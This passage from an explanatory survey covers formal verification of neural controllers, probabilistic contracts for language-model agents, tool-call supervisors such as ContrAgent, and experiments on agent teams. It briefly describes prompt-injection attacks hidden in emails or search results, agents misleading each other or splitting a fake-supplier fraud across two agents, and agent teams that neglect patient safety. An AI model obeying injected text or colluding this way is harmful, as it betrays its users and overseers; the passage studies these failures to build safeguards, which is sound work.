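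The first term is at most 1. The error in the previous sensor reading contributes at most 0.25, and the error in the current one contributes at most 0.5 because it counts double. The network's deviation is less than 1.25. The sum is less than 3, so the car is always within 3 units of the centre.

The argument is circular in the way described earlier, since the network's contract assumes readings within 3.25, and the readings stay in that range only because the network satisfies its contract. The argument is still sound, by induction. If the car starts at rest in the centre with no wind, its first readings are in range. Whenever the positions so far are within 3, the readings are within 3.25, so the contract applies and the next position is also within 3. The car therefore never leaves the road.

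An alternative is to calculate, step by step, every state that the network and the machine could reach together. This is more automatic, but Daggitt and colleagues say it rarely covers more than a few hundred steps. Sasaki et al. (2026) report on a yearly competition for such closed-loop problems, which complements VNN-COMP's tests of networks in isolation.

### Finding the condition on the network

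The proof about the car depends on a good choice of ψ. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer take theirs from control theory, where engineers have already proved that controllers within certain limits are safe. They then check that the network stays within those limits. Their method can also prove safety with no time limit, but they joined the proof about the network to the proof about the machine by hand. Daggitt and colleagues' language, Vehicle, translates one statement of ψ for both the verifier and the theorem prover, so both proofs refer to the same condition.

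Other researchers divide the problem further. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2023) starts from a set of states that the system should never leave, such as the positions within 3 of the centre line. Proving that the system stays in the set requires reasoning about the network and its surroundings together, and the paper breaks this task into smaller ones. *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, by Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, instead divides the driving task into segments such as straights and turns. If the car leaves each segment in a state that the next one allows for, the proofs combine in the same way as the sequential contracts.

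### A network that chooses drug doses

In Daggitt and colleagues' second example, a network chooses doses of a drug. Its inputs are the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The concentration must never exceed a safe maximum, however many doses the patient receives.

After a dose, the concentration rises to a peak and then decays. If the body absorbs the drug at rate kₐ and eliminates it at rate kₑ, the peak comes at time

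ln(kₐ/kₑ) / (kₐ − kₑ).

With the example's rates of 3.5 and 4.5, the drug from a dose peaks after about 0.25 units of time, and doses are 2 units apart. The drug left from earlier doses is therefore already declining when a new dose is given. Until the next dose, the concentration can't exceed the level at the time of the new dose plus that dose's own peak. The condition ψ is that this sum is at most the safe maximum for every permitted input, and induction on the number of doses proves the property for the whole treatment.

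The team trained a small network, with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, to satisfy ψ. A verifier confirmed that it did, and the team proved the rest in about 1,200 lines in the theorem prover Rocq. As far as the team knows, this was the first such proof in a general-purpose theorem prover that holds for unlimited time for a neural controller of a continuously changing system.

The proof covers patients aged 18 to 89 with temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C, so a device that relied on it would have to withhold doses from patients with hypothermia. The proof also treats the body as a single volume of blood, which is a standard simplification. Rocq accepts the verifier's result as an axiom without checking ψ(N) itself, so anyone who relies on the proof must also trust the verifier and Vehicle.

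### When the sensor is a camera

The car's theorem assumes that the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25. If the car gets its position from a camera and a second network, someone has to justify that assumption. A perception contract does this by limiting how far the network's estimate may be from the truth under stated conditions. These conditions are hard to state because nobody has a formula for all the pictures a camera might take from a given position in every kind of weather.

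Researchers have often studied this problem with TaxiNet, an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading error.

One solution is to replace the camera with a generator, a network trained to produce the pictures that a camera would take. In a VNN-COMP problem based on an aircraft-taxiing controller of this kind, the generator receives the aircraft's position and heading and two further numbers that stand for changes in the surroundings. Joined to the controller, it forms a single network with four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. The verifier then checks that, in each region of inputs x, the steering output y satisfies

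Ax + b + L ≤ y ≤ Ax + b + U,

where A and b describe a simple linear controller and L and U are the permitted errors. If this holds, a proof about the aircraft can use the linear formula in place of a network with about 200,000 parameters. But the contract covers only pictures that the generator can produce. If it never learned to draw a wet taxiway at sunset, the proof does not cover one.

Corina Pasareanu and colleagues took a statistical approach in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023). They ran TaxiNet's network on a representative set of pictures and counted how often it confused one position with another. They then replaced the camera and the network with a table of these frequencies. Suppose that of 1,000 pictures taken left of the line, the network places 950 on the left, 40 in the centre and 10 on the right. Whenever the modelled aircraft is on the left,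 it then receives one of these three answers at random, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. Existing software can calculate the chance that the modelled aircraft leaves the taxiway.

This makes the size of the network irrelevant, but the result is only as reliable as the table. Even if the network makes no serious error on 1,000 independent pictures, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, and ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million independent pictures without a serious error. The table also treats successive errors as unrelated. Suppose the network is wrong 5% of the time and three errors in a row put the aircraft on the grass. Independent errors would do this in about one of every 8,000 sets of three pictures, but errors caused by glare that lasts for several seconds could do it in close to one in 20.

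*Scenario-Based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) deals with part of this problem by building a separate table for each kind of condition, such as bright or dark surroundings. It combines the results to bound the chance of failure as the conditions change. This helps only with conditions that someone anticipated and collected pictures of.

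Pasareanu and colleagues have also worked in the opposite direction, analysing the aircraft without its perception network to calculate which sequences of estimates would keep it safe. The result is the weakest contract that any perception network would have to meet, and it is derived from the hazard, as Leveson recommends. Engineers still have to find out whether their network meets it. A limit such as 0.25 is hard to check while the car or aircraft is moving, because the system would need another way to measure its true position.

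### Contracts for text

Large language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters, over a thousand times as many as the largest network in VNN-COMP. Their users also rarely want a property as simple as a limit on a steering angle. Research on verifying larger models has started, and Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint on large GPT models.

The competition's own problems about text involve a much smaller network. Their designers wanted to prove that a chatbot's filter recognises certain kinds of message, such as a user asking whether they are talking to a machine, however the user words it. They took example sentences and produced variants of each by changing letters, swapping words and having a language model rephrase it. Another language model turned each variant into a list of 30 numbers, and the designers found the smallest box that contained the lists for all the variants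 of a sentence. The verifier had to prove that a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

One proposed use of such classifiers is to screen messages before they reach a larger model. The classifier has about 4,000 parameters, and its contract covers every point in the box. But the contract assumes that the numbers the classifier receives from the unverified language model lie inside the box, and a user's new wording may produce numbers outside it.

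## Can guarantees be composed for language-model agents?

A developer can connect two language-model agents with a sentence of English, such as "send your draft to the reviewer and revise it until she approves". This makes teams of agents easy to assemble, but it leaves an engineer little to specify in a contract. The message between the agents can be any text, and nobody can define which texts the reviewer should accept. The agents' networks are also far larger than verifiers can handle.

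Some researchers have therefore weakened the contract by making it probabilistic, so that a component may break its guarantee some of the time, as long as someone can bound how often. Others write contracts that constrain only the model's tool calls, which are the requests an agent uses to send an email, make a payment or change a file.

### Three layers for a care robot

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a care robot controlled by a language model. A caregiver asks the robot to visit three rooms before 15:00, check on the residents, bring water if they need it, and not disturb anyone during rest periods. The model writes a plan, and three layers of software check it in turn.

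The user layer checks the plan against the caregiver's intent and the home's rules before the robot observes its surroundings. It would reject a plan that omitted the water. The operational layer uses sensor data to check whether the robot may act in the present conditions. It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and sets a speed limit in a dim corridor. While the robot moves, the functional layer stops it when a resident steps into its path and limits the force of its arm. Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption, as in the sequential rule of assume-guarantee reasoning, but here each guarantee holds only with some probability.

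Bensalem and colleagues argue that at least three layers are needed, because the relevant information arrives at three different times. Nobody can tell from the plan alone that Room 15 is off limits today, or from the state of the room that the arm will push too hard. Their argument is convincing about when the checks have to happen, but less so about the number of components, because they count a single component that checks at three different times as three layers with hidden boundaries. A better reason for separating the layers is that an auditor can then measure how often each one succeeds.

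### Multiplying and adding probabilities

Let U, O and F be the events that the user, operational and functional guarantees hold. A run is safe if all three do. If engineers know how often each layer succeeds when the earlier ones have succeeded, they can multiply:

P(safe) = P(U) × P(O given U) × P(F given U and O).

This is exact and does not assume that the layers fail independently. Bensalem and colleagues' illustrative values give 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 ≈ 0.86.

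Engineers may know only how often each layer succeeds overall. They can then fall back on the rule for chains of steps, that the chance of any failure is at most the sum of the separate chances, so

P(safe) ≥ 1 − (sum of the failure rates).

In the example, the overall success rates are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, so the lower bound is 1 − 0.05 − 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.77. Given only these rates, the true value could be anywhere from 0.77 to 0.90, the rate of the weakest layer. Multiplying the rates gives 0.79, which is correct if the failures are independent but is not a guarantee.

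The bound becomes weaker as the number of components grows:

| Components, each succeeding 99% of the time | Guaranteed success | Success if failures are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 100 | None | 0.37 |

If each of a hundred components failed on a different 1% of runs, every run would contain a failure. To guarantee that the whole system succeeds on at least 99% of runs, each component would have to succeed on 99.99% of them, and showing this by testing would take about 30,000 independent trials per component without a failure. The same arithmetic applies to the steps of a long chain of reasoning.

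A weak layer also limits how much improving the other layers can help. If worn sensors reduce the operational layer's rate to 0.75, the guarantee for the robot falls to 0.62. Raising the other two layers' rates to 0.99 brings it back only to 0.73.

### Estimates, drift and teams

Bensalem and colleagues describe these formulas as targets for certification, because nobody can yet estimate the probabilities reliably for language-model agents. The usual statistical methods assume independent trials, but each step of an agent's run depends on the steps before it, and the same instruction can produce different plans. The uncertainty also grows as engineers combine more layers. If engineers replace the language model, they can keep the contracts but have to measure all the rates again.

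Layers that use the same language model may fail together. The bound still holds, because a run on which all three layers fail is only one unsafe run. But the bound becomes too pessimistic, so engineers may be unable to certify a system that is good enough.

Drift is a harder problem, because the surroundings may change or the model may start to write kinds of plan that never came up in testing. An ordinary contract guarantees nothing once its assumption fails, even slightly. Bensalem and colleagues would prefer contracts whose guarantees weaken in proportion to the violation. That requires a way to measure the size of a violation, which is straightforward for speeds and times but not for the meaning of a plan. For example, "wake the resident" and "don't wake the resident" are nearly the same text but have opposite meanings.

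The framework covers only single agents, and Bensalem and colleagues say that extending it to teams is their highest priority once they have solved the other problems. The user layer checks a request from a person, but an agent in a team also acts on messages from other agents. They suggest adding a layer that would trace every instruction back to a person authorized to give it. It is unclear how this would help with another danger they mention, in which agents mislead one another by sharing facts selectively, without sending any overtly malicious message.

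### Contracts about the order of tool calls

Tool calls are easier to specify than text because they have a fixed form. A refund call, for example, has an amount and an account number, regardless of the reasoning that led to it. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a program that checks each call against the calls before it. Its contracts use temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "next", "until" and "eventually". One contract requires an approval before any refund and limits refunds to $42. If the agent requests a $50 refund, ContrAgent blocks the call before it runs, even if the agent has approval.

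ContrAgent translates each contract into a simple machine that reads the calls one at a time and tracks whether the agent can still comply. The check uses no language model and always gives the same verdict for the same sequence of calls. Xiao and colleagues prove that, for safety properties in the technical sense and when the contract's assumption holds, checking during a run finds a violation if and only if checking the finished record does. "Every refund is eventually followed by a confirmation" is a liveness property, so no call can break it while the session continues. When the session ends, ContrAgent reminds the agent of any missing confirmation and records a violation if the agent still doesn't send one.

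ContrAgent was tested on simulated customer-service tasks in seven domains, such as banking and healthcare, with 40 tasks in each. Success is the share of permitted tasks the agent completed, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks it did not carry out.

| Safeguard | Success | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% |
| A second language model judging each call | 24% | 98% |
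| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, safety under written instructions fell to 45%, while ContrAgent kept it at 98%. Success with ContrAgent fell to 68%, because the contracts can prevent harmful actions but don't make the agent more capable.

A second test used recorded attacks in which someone had hidden instructions in an email or search result that the agent would read. ContrAgent reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3% across 22 models, helped by a list of legitimate recipients that came partly from the benchmark's own record of what each task should do. In 82% of the attacks it missed, the agent made no malicious tool call. Some attackers, for example, only wanted the agent to write something in its reply, which a contract about tool calls does not cover.

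ContrAgent also relies on the surrounding software to report every call faithfully, and on people to check the contracts, which a language model helps to draft. ContrAgent started from software made by Sponsio Labs, where Xiao and Liu work, so they have a commercial interest in the result. Xiao and colleagues leave composing contracts across several agents to future work. Separate contracts for each agent would not be enough in Spera's accounting department, where one agent registers a fake supplier and the other pays it. At least one contract would have to cover both agents' calls.

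### A proof with every call

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), the agent must send a mathematical proof with each tool call. A program called the Airlock runs the call only if the proof is correct, so nobody has to trust the agent.

In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract says that the agent may commit at most €2,000, may send the passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels with a rating of at least 7 out of 10. Let C be the condition that all these clauses hold. For each call, the agent must prove that

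for every state s that satisfies C and fits what the agent can see, every state s′ that the call could lead to also satisfies C.

If the agent has already committed €900, it can prove this for a suitable hotel at €1,000 but not for one at €1,200. It doesn't have to prove anything about the rest of its plan. The full rule also accounts for changes that occur while the agent prepares the proof.

The contract starts in a state that satisfies C, and the same kind of induction as for the car in the crosswind shows that C holds throughout the session, even if the agent is malicious or an attacker has hijacked it. Ciliberto and colleagues have formalised the framework in the theorem prover Lean, which has checked their proofs.

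None of the theorem's assumptions requires the agent to be competent or honest, but several concern the world around it:

- The proof checker and the Airlock work correctly.
- The description of each tool includes everything that could happen while it runs, including changes the tool does not cause.
- The Airlock's records remain true of the world, so that a hotel can't add a charge that the records miss.
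- The agent has no other way to act, such as its own internet connection.

The clauses also have to express what the family wants. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that a contract could require a flight and a hotel without requiring their dates to match, so the agent could satisfy every clause by booking a useless trip. No one can prove whether a hotel suits a family, so the parties agree in advance on a judge, such as a particular language model with fixed instructions. A hotel could still write its description to sway that judge. The contract covers harm to people outside the agreement only if someone writes a clause about it.

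This framework has a composition rule for tools, but not for agents. Developers can package a payment tool or a booking tool as a module with its own proofs. Each module also has an "idle" description of what may change in it while other tools run. For instance, a shop might charge an earlier payment during a hotel booking. To reuse the proofs, developers must show that running one tool changes other modules only in ways their idle descriptions allow. The framework so far covers one agent under one contract. Ciliberto and colleagues leave its practical evaluation to later work, which matters because an agent that can't find proofs in time would be safe but useless.

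### One manager and eight coders

Most teams of agents have no such contracts. Developers train and test a model as a single agent and then run several copies of it together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the safe behaviour of one agent carries over to a team, using five of Anthropic's Claude models.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14, so the agents had to either miss cases or exceed the cost limit.

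The researchers compared a single agent doing the whole task with a team in which a manager divided the work into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders, who could not message each other. They ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for the other two models.

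A second task asked for a news recommender that would attract many views while showing little misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent, or even from the same team's behaviour on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. They had a language model read the records of each run and note whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. They then estimated how much each arrangement improved on the ordinary team, before and after accounting for these three behaviours.

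| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team (points) | Gain left after accounting for the behaviours (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| One coder as safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Safety document from the manager | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Most of the single agent's advantage disappears once the behaviours are taken into account. The safety document seems to work differently, by making the coders more cautious within their own modules. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The model that labelled the records had access to the outcome of each run, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. In the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

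Combining a safety lead with a safety document was the most reliable remedy. The lead was responsible for the finished program and could change any module. In the sepsis task, this combination brought teams back to the level of single agents. In the news task, it brought them within a few points of that level, except with Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every coder to take responsibility for the whole system.

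The coders can all meet their modules' specifications while nobody is responsible for the property that matters. The most reliable remedy is to have one agent check and repair the assembled program, which is close to what Kästner and colleagues recommended for ordinary software. This remedy does not let us infer the team's safety from facts about its members.

### Agents that serve different people

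The coders shared a goal, but the agents in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) each serve a different person while drawing on the same limited resource. The paper compares teams of these agents with a coordinator, a single agent that serves everyone. It measures how well the group does overall rather than safety, although some scenarios involve urgent patients.

The table shows results for two Claude models in three of the four settings, as a percentage of the best possible outcome. The agents in these teams could send each other messages or comments.

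| Shared resource | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget for research jobs | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Test machines needed before a software release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Appointments at a full clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and one person made a special request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

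Paliskara and colleagues chose tasks in which current models could easily handle each person's request alone, so tests of single agents would not have revealed these problems. In the computing-budget task, many agents in large teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. The personal assistants had a problem with timing. Someone sent the ordering agent the special request in at least 94% of cases, but that agent had the message in view when it ordered in only 47% to 67%.

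Different remedies worked in different settings. Teams of four and eight agents shared the computing budget better with a team lead instructed to rank jobs by value than with the coordinator. Allowing only a lead to place the group's order was no better than running the same episode again, but a rule in the ordering software that blocked checkout until the agent had read all its messages did help. In reruns of episodes where Opus 5 teams had ignored the request, the teams honoured it 73% of the time with this rule and 46% without it. The rule enforces an assumption that the agents' interface had left out, and an engineer can add the rule without specifying anything about the model.

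More communication was not always better. At the clinic, agents using four of the five models did at least as well without messaging as with it, perhaps because they could still share notes on patients. Paliskara and colleagues also cite a 2025 study of 260 team configurations, in which Kim and colleagues found that coordination lowered accuracy on tasks with sequential steps.

### The same choices in different groups

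*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment that clearly separates individual behaviour from group results. Each group had nine agents and up to eight jobs, and each agent chose whether to send its request to an option called A. The researchers added a number to each agent's prompt. In one condition, all nine agents in a group received the same number, and in the other they received different numbers. Both conditions used the same overall set of prompts and differed only in how the researchers distributed them among the groups.

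With one model, Sol, agents chose A almost equally often in the two conditions, in 160 and 158 of 216 requests. But groups with a common number completed 5.1 of the eight jobs on average, and none completed all eight. Groups with different numbers completed 7.3 on average, and nine completed all eight.

An evaluator who knew only how often a single agent chooses A would have predicted the same result for both conditions. The separate success rates in the probability bound have the same weakness, because they do not show which events happen together. To predict how these groups would perform, the evaluator would also need to know which prompts went to the same group and how the agents' choices varied with the number.

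## Two views on whether neural networks can learn compositional reasoning

The dispute over whether neural networks can reason compositionally is older than language models. Both sides accept that networks often answer questions that require combining several facts. They disagree about whether training can produce a network that represents the parts separately and combines them by rule, so that it also handles combinations that were not in its training data.

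The answer depends partly on how compositionality is defined. In the workshop talk *No One Metric is Enough!*, Pavlick (2022) contrasts a lenient definition with a strict one. The lenient definition is Frege's principle that words and structure determine a sentence's meaning. Every neural network that reads sentences meets it by construction, so Pavlick sees nothing interesting to debate. The strict definition requires a system's representations of "the cat is on the mat" and "the mat is on the cat" to consist of the same parts. It isn't obvious that a neural network can represent sentences this way.

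### The argument from systematicity

The strict definition comes from *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988), which is still the standard statement of the sceptical view. Its target was connectionism, the theory that the mind is a network of simple connected units. Fodor and Pylyshyn defended the "classical" alternative, in which thinking means operating on structured symbols, much as a computer program does. Their main argument runs roughly as follows:

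1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. Symbol systems explain why. If both thoughts consist of the same parts, joined by the same rules, then a mind that can form one can form the other.
3. A network either has structured symbols of this kind or lacks them.
4. If it lacks them, nothing about it explains why the two abilities go together.
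5. If it has them, it is only one way of implementing a symbol system, and connectionism is not a rival theory of thought.

To illustrate the first premise, Fodor and Pylyshyn imagine someone who learns English by memorising an enormous phrase book. That person could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have gaps like this, and Fodor and Pylyshyn would bet that animals don't either. An animal that can learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle should also be able to learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger than the square.

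The fourth premise was aimed at networks in which each node stands for a whole thought or feature. The nodes for "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" may have similar labels, but the labels don't affect what the network does, and it could contain either node without the other. Splitting the thought into features such as "John as lover" and "the girl as beloved" doesn't help, because "John as lover" has no more in common with "John as beloved" than with "has a handle". Such a network could also infer P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q", or make such inferences only from premises it acquired on a certain day.

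A connectionist could reply that brains happen to contain only networks with both nodes. Fodor and Pylyshyn answer that this merely stipulates systematicity, and that the connectionist has to describe a mechanism that enforces it. This demand still applies to newer networks. Finding one systematic network doesn't meet it, because that doesn't explain why training produces networks of that kind.

### Shortcuts in training

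Fodor and Pylyshyn described learning in networks as a kind of statistical modelling, in which the connections come to reflect which things tend to occur together. Today's sceptics argue, similarly, that training rewards any solution that fits the examples, and that a compositional rule is seldom the only one.

Suppose a network learns to caption pictures from examples that are all blue squares or red circles. It could learn one rule for colours and another for shapes, or it could ignore shape and learn to caption anything blue "blue square" and anything red "red circle". Both solutions have zero error on the training examples, so training error alone doesn't favour the first. Their captions differ only for combinations missing from the training examples, such as a blue circle.

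This shows that fitting the data doesn't guarantee a compositional solution, though training may still find one. If the examples also included green squares, yellow circles and a few hundred other pairings, the shortcut would need a separate entry for each pair, while the two rules would hardly grow. Experiments are needed to determine whether training would then tend to produce the rules.

### Two lookups in one attention layer

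Other sceptical arguments, mostly about the transformer, concern limits on what a network can compute, whatever weights it learns. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a list of numbers for each token through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position collect information from other positions by taking a weighted average. The largest weights go to the tokens that best match a query computed at that position. A layer usually has several attention heads, each computing its own average.

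*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) studies a task with two lookups. The prompt lists the mothers of n people ("the mother of John is Helen") and the professions of n people ("Helen is a doctor"), then ends with a question about the profession of John's mother. The paper proves that a single attention layer can't do this reliably if the lists are long enough.

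The proof involves three imaginary people. Grace has the list of mothers, Faye has the list of professions, and Xavier has to name the profession of John's mother. All three know the question is about John. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier a message but can't talk to each other. Grace only has to send "Helen". Faye doesn't know who John's mother is, so her message must let Xavier work out the profession of anyone on her list. If her list has n people and there are n possible professions, there are nⁿ possible lists, and she needs log₂(nⁿ) = n log₂ n bits to tell them apart. If she sends fewer, at least two different lists produce the same message, and Xavier can't know which is right.

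An attention layer puts the list of professions in Faye's position. At the token "John", each head computes

(F + G + X) / (F′ + G′ + X′),

where F is the weighted sum of everything the head collects from Faye's part of the prompt, F′ is the total weight on that part, and the other letters are the same quantities for Grace's and Xavier's parts. F consists of d numbers and F′ is one number. With H heads and p bits per number, H(d + 1)p bits get through from Faye's list. The layer must therefore sometimes fail if

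H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n.

For example, 8 heads with 64 numbers each and 16 bits per number can carry 8,320 bits. With 1,000 people, Faye needs about 9,966 bits, so the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 5.5% over random lists and questions. With 16 heads, the theorem would set no minimum error rate. For a layer with 96 heads of 128 numbers each, it would set none for lists of up to about 14,000 people. The guaranteed error rate stays below one third however long the lists are.

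The theorem also isn't specific to composition. Peng and colleagues point out that the same proof covers a single lookup, such as "where was Einstein born?", if the answer has to appear at the last token. The limit arises because the information needed for the lookup is in the wrong place when the lookup happens. A second layer can fix this, since the first can bring "Helen" to John's position and the second can look up her profession. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't extend to several layers. They also warn that function composition is a specific mathematical operation, while compositionality is a far broader, informal idea.

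### Deeper transformers

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proved the first limit on what transformers with several layers can compute that doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture. It applies to decoders, the transformers behind today's language models, in which each position can collect information only from earlier positions. The task chains L table lookups, and the prompt gives the tables in reverse order, so the table needed last comes first. When the decoder processes that table, it can't use anything from the tables that follow it in the prompt. A decoder with L layers fails at this task unless it is very wide, but a quite small decoder with L + 1 layers can succeed.

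"Very wide" has a precise meaning here. The proof covers L layers whenever

Hdp ≤ n^(1/2^(4L)),

where n is now the number of tokens in the prompt. For two layers the exponent is 1/256. Even if Hdp were only 2, the prompt would need at least 2²⁵⁶ tokens, or about 10⁷⁷, before the theorem applied. The result matters to theorists because it shows that depth can be worth much more than width. It sets no limit on any model that anyone could build.

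Other limits apply to transformers with any fixed number of layers but rest on conjectures. Peng and colleagues observe that a computer can simulate such a transformer using memory that grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length. Computer scientists call the class of problems solvable in this much memory L. Most believe that L doesn't include reachability, the problem of whether a path connects two points, as in the earlier example of the database and the website. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve reachability in a single pass for networks of every size.

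Conjectures of this sort deserve more caution than they used to get. In October 2026, a group of long-standing conjectures about the speed of textbook algorithms turned out to be false. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) cites this as a reason to value limits proved without relying on conjectures. The conjecture about reachability was not among those refuted. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of proofs by an OpenAI model as of 7 October, includes a proof that randomness adds no power to computation with logarithmic memory, but it lists no theorem on whether reachability is in L.

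### Building algebra into the network

If training doesn't reliably find compositional rules, designers can try to build them in. Gavranović and colleagues (2024), in the position paper *Categorical Deep Learning Is an Algebraic Theory of All Architectures*, propose category theory as a general way to do this. The designer states an algebraic law that the network's function must obey, then derives an architecture that obeys it whatever the weights are.

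A network that reads a list one item at a time is a simple case. Let h be the function it computes, e a starting value and g a small learned component, and require that

h(empty list) = e and h(x followed by rest) = g(x, h(rest)).

The network's value for the whole list then depends only on the first item and the network's value for the rest. This is the same kind of condition that defined a compositional property of a system. Because the network uses the same g at every step, it accepts lists of any length, including lists far longer than those in training. To add up a list, it only has to learn that e is 0 and g is addition. The framework also covers networks that process trees, and image networks whose output shifts when the picture shifts.

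This would provide the kind of mechanism Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, but it guarantees only the form of the computation. If the trained g is off by 0.01 in the same direction at each step, the sum of a thousand numbers will be off by 10. The designer also has to know the right law, which is easy for adding lists, but nobody has a complete set of laws for ordinary English.

### Tensor products

On the other side of the dispute, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky responded to the dilemma with a method he published in full in 1990, which showed how a network could represent structure without a separate unit for each symbol. The method, called tensor-product representation, gives each word a list of numbers and each role, such as subject or object, another list.

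Take "the octopus ate the fish" and leave out the verb. Let

octopus = (1, 2), fish = (3, 1), subject = (0.6, 0.8), object = (0.8, −0.6).

The network binds a word to a role by multiplying every number in the word by every number in the role. Each binding produces a two-by-two grid, and the network adds the grids together.

| | Row 1 | Row 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Octopus as subject | 0.6, 0.8 | 1.2, 1.6 |
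| Fish as object | 2.4, −1.8 | 0.8, −0.6 |
| Sum | 3, −1 | 2, 1 |

Four units with activities 3, −1, 2 and 1 now represent the pair, and none of them stands for the octopus or the fish. To find the subject, a later layer multiplies each row by the subject role and adds:

3 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0.8 = 1 and 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.

The result is (1, 2), the octopus. Using the object role instead gives (3, 1), the fish. The fish disappears from the first calculation because the two roles are perpendicular, meaning that 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.6) = 0.

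For the sentence "the fish eats the octopus", the network uses the same four lists and the same operations but gets a different sum (2.6 and 1.8 in the first row, 2.2 and −0.4 in the second). A network that can bind any word to either role can therefore represent both sentences, as systematicity requires.

The method has drawbacks. With three roles in two dimensions, some of the roles must overlap, so reading out the subject returns "octopus" mixed with traces of other words. Representing a sentence inside another sentence also requires roles within roles. If words have 100 numbers and roles have 10, a simple sentence needs 1,000 numbers, but one with five levels of nesting needs ten million.

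Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the octopus isn't really present in the sum and so can't cause anything. I think this version of the objection is weak, since a later layer can recover the octopus with four multiplications and act on the result. The demand for a mechanism is harder to meet, because Smolensky chose the lists and the operations himself, and his construction doesn't show that training would produce anything similar in a network.

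In a broader reply, *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) argued that connectionists had been trying to represent structure in networks for years, so the main disagreement couldn't be about whether representations have structure.

### How compositional are people?

Sceptics hold networks to a standard that people may not fully meet. The psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland, leading connectionists, gave the example "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". The sentence follows the rules of English, but hardly anyone can understand it on first reading. They concluded that unlimited recursion is not essential to human thought.

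Context also affects how people combine words. The Gradient's *How to Stop Worrying About Compositionality* describes an example from the linguist Charles Fillmore, in which children are playing inside an abandoned bus in a junkyard. People find it hard to say whether "the children are on the bus" is true, though they readily say "in the bus" would be better. In an experiment, the psychologist James Hampton asked people to imagine a fish that is also a vehicle. Some imagined it with a saddle, and others with a surgically implanted pressurised compartment. Neither idea follows from the meanings of "fish" and "vehicle" alone.

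People also have to be taught some compositional skills, such as long multiplication. If people learn such methods from examples and practice, networks may be able to learn them too, even though they start without them. Experiments on meta-learning, which trains a network on many small learning problems, test a version of this idea.

Fodor and Pylyshyn have a good answer to the point about hard sentences. People easily follow "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", which is also recursive, so the difficulty of the hard sentences probably comes from limited memory. Human lapses also follow a pattern. People fail on long or nested sentences, but no known speaker understands "John loves the girl" and not "the girl loves John". Evidence that people are only partly compositional therefore lowers the standard for networks, but a network with arbitrary gaps still falls short of it.

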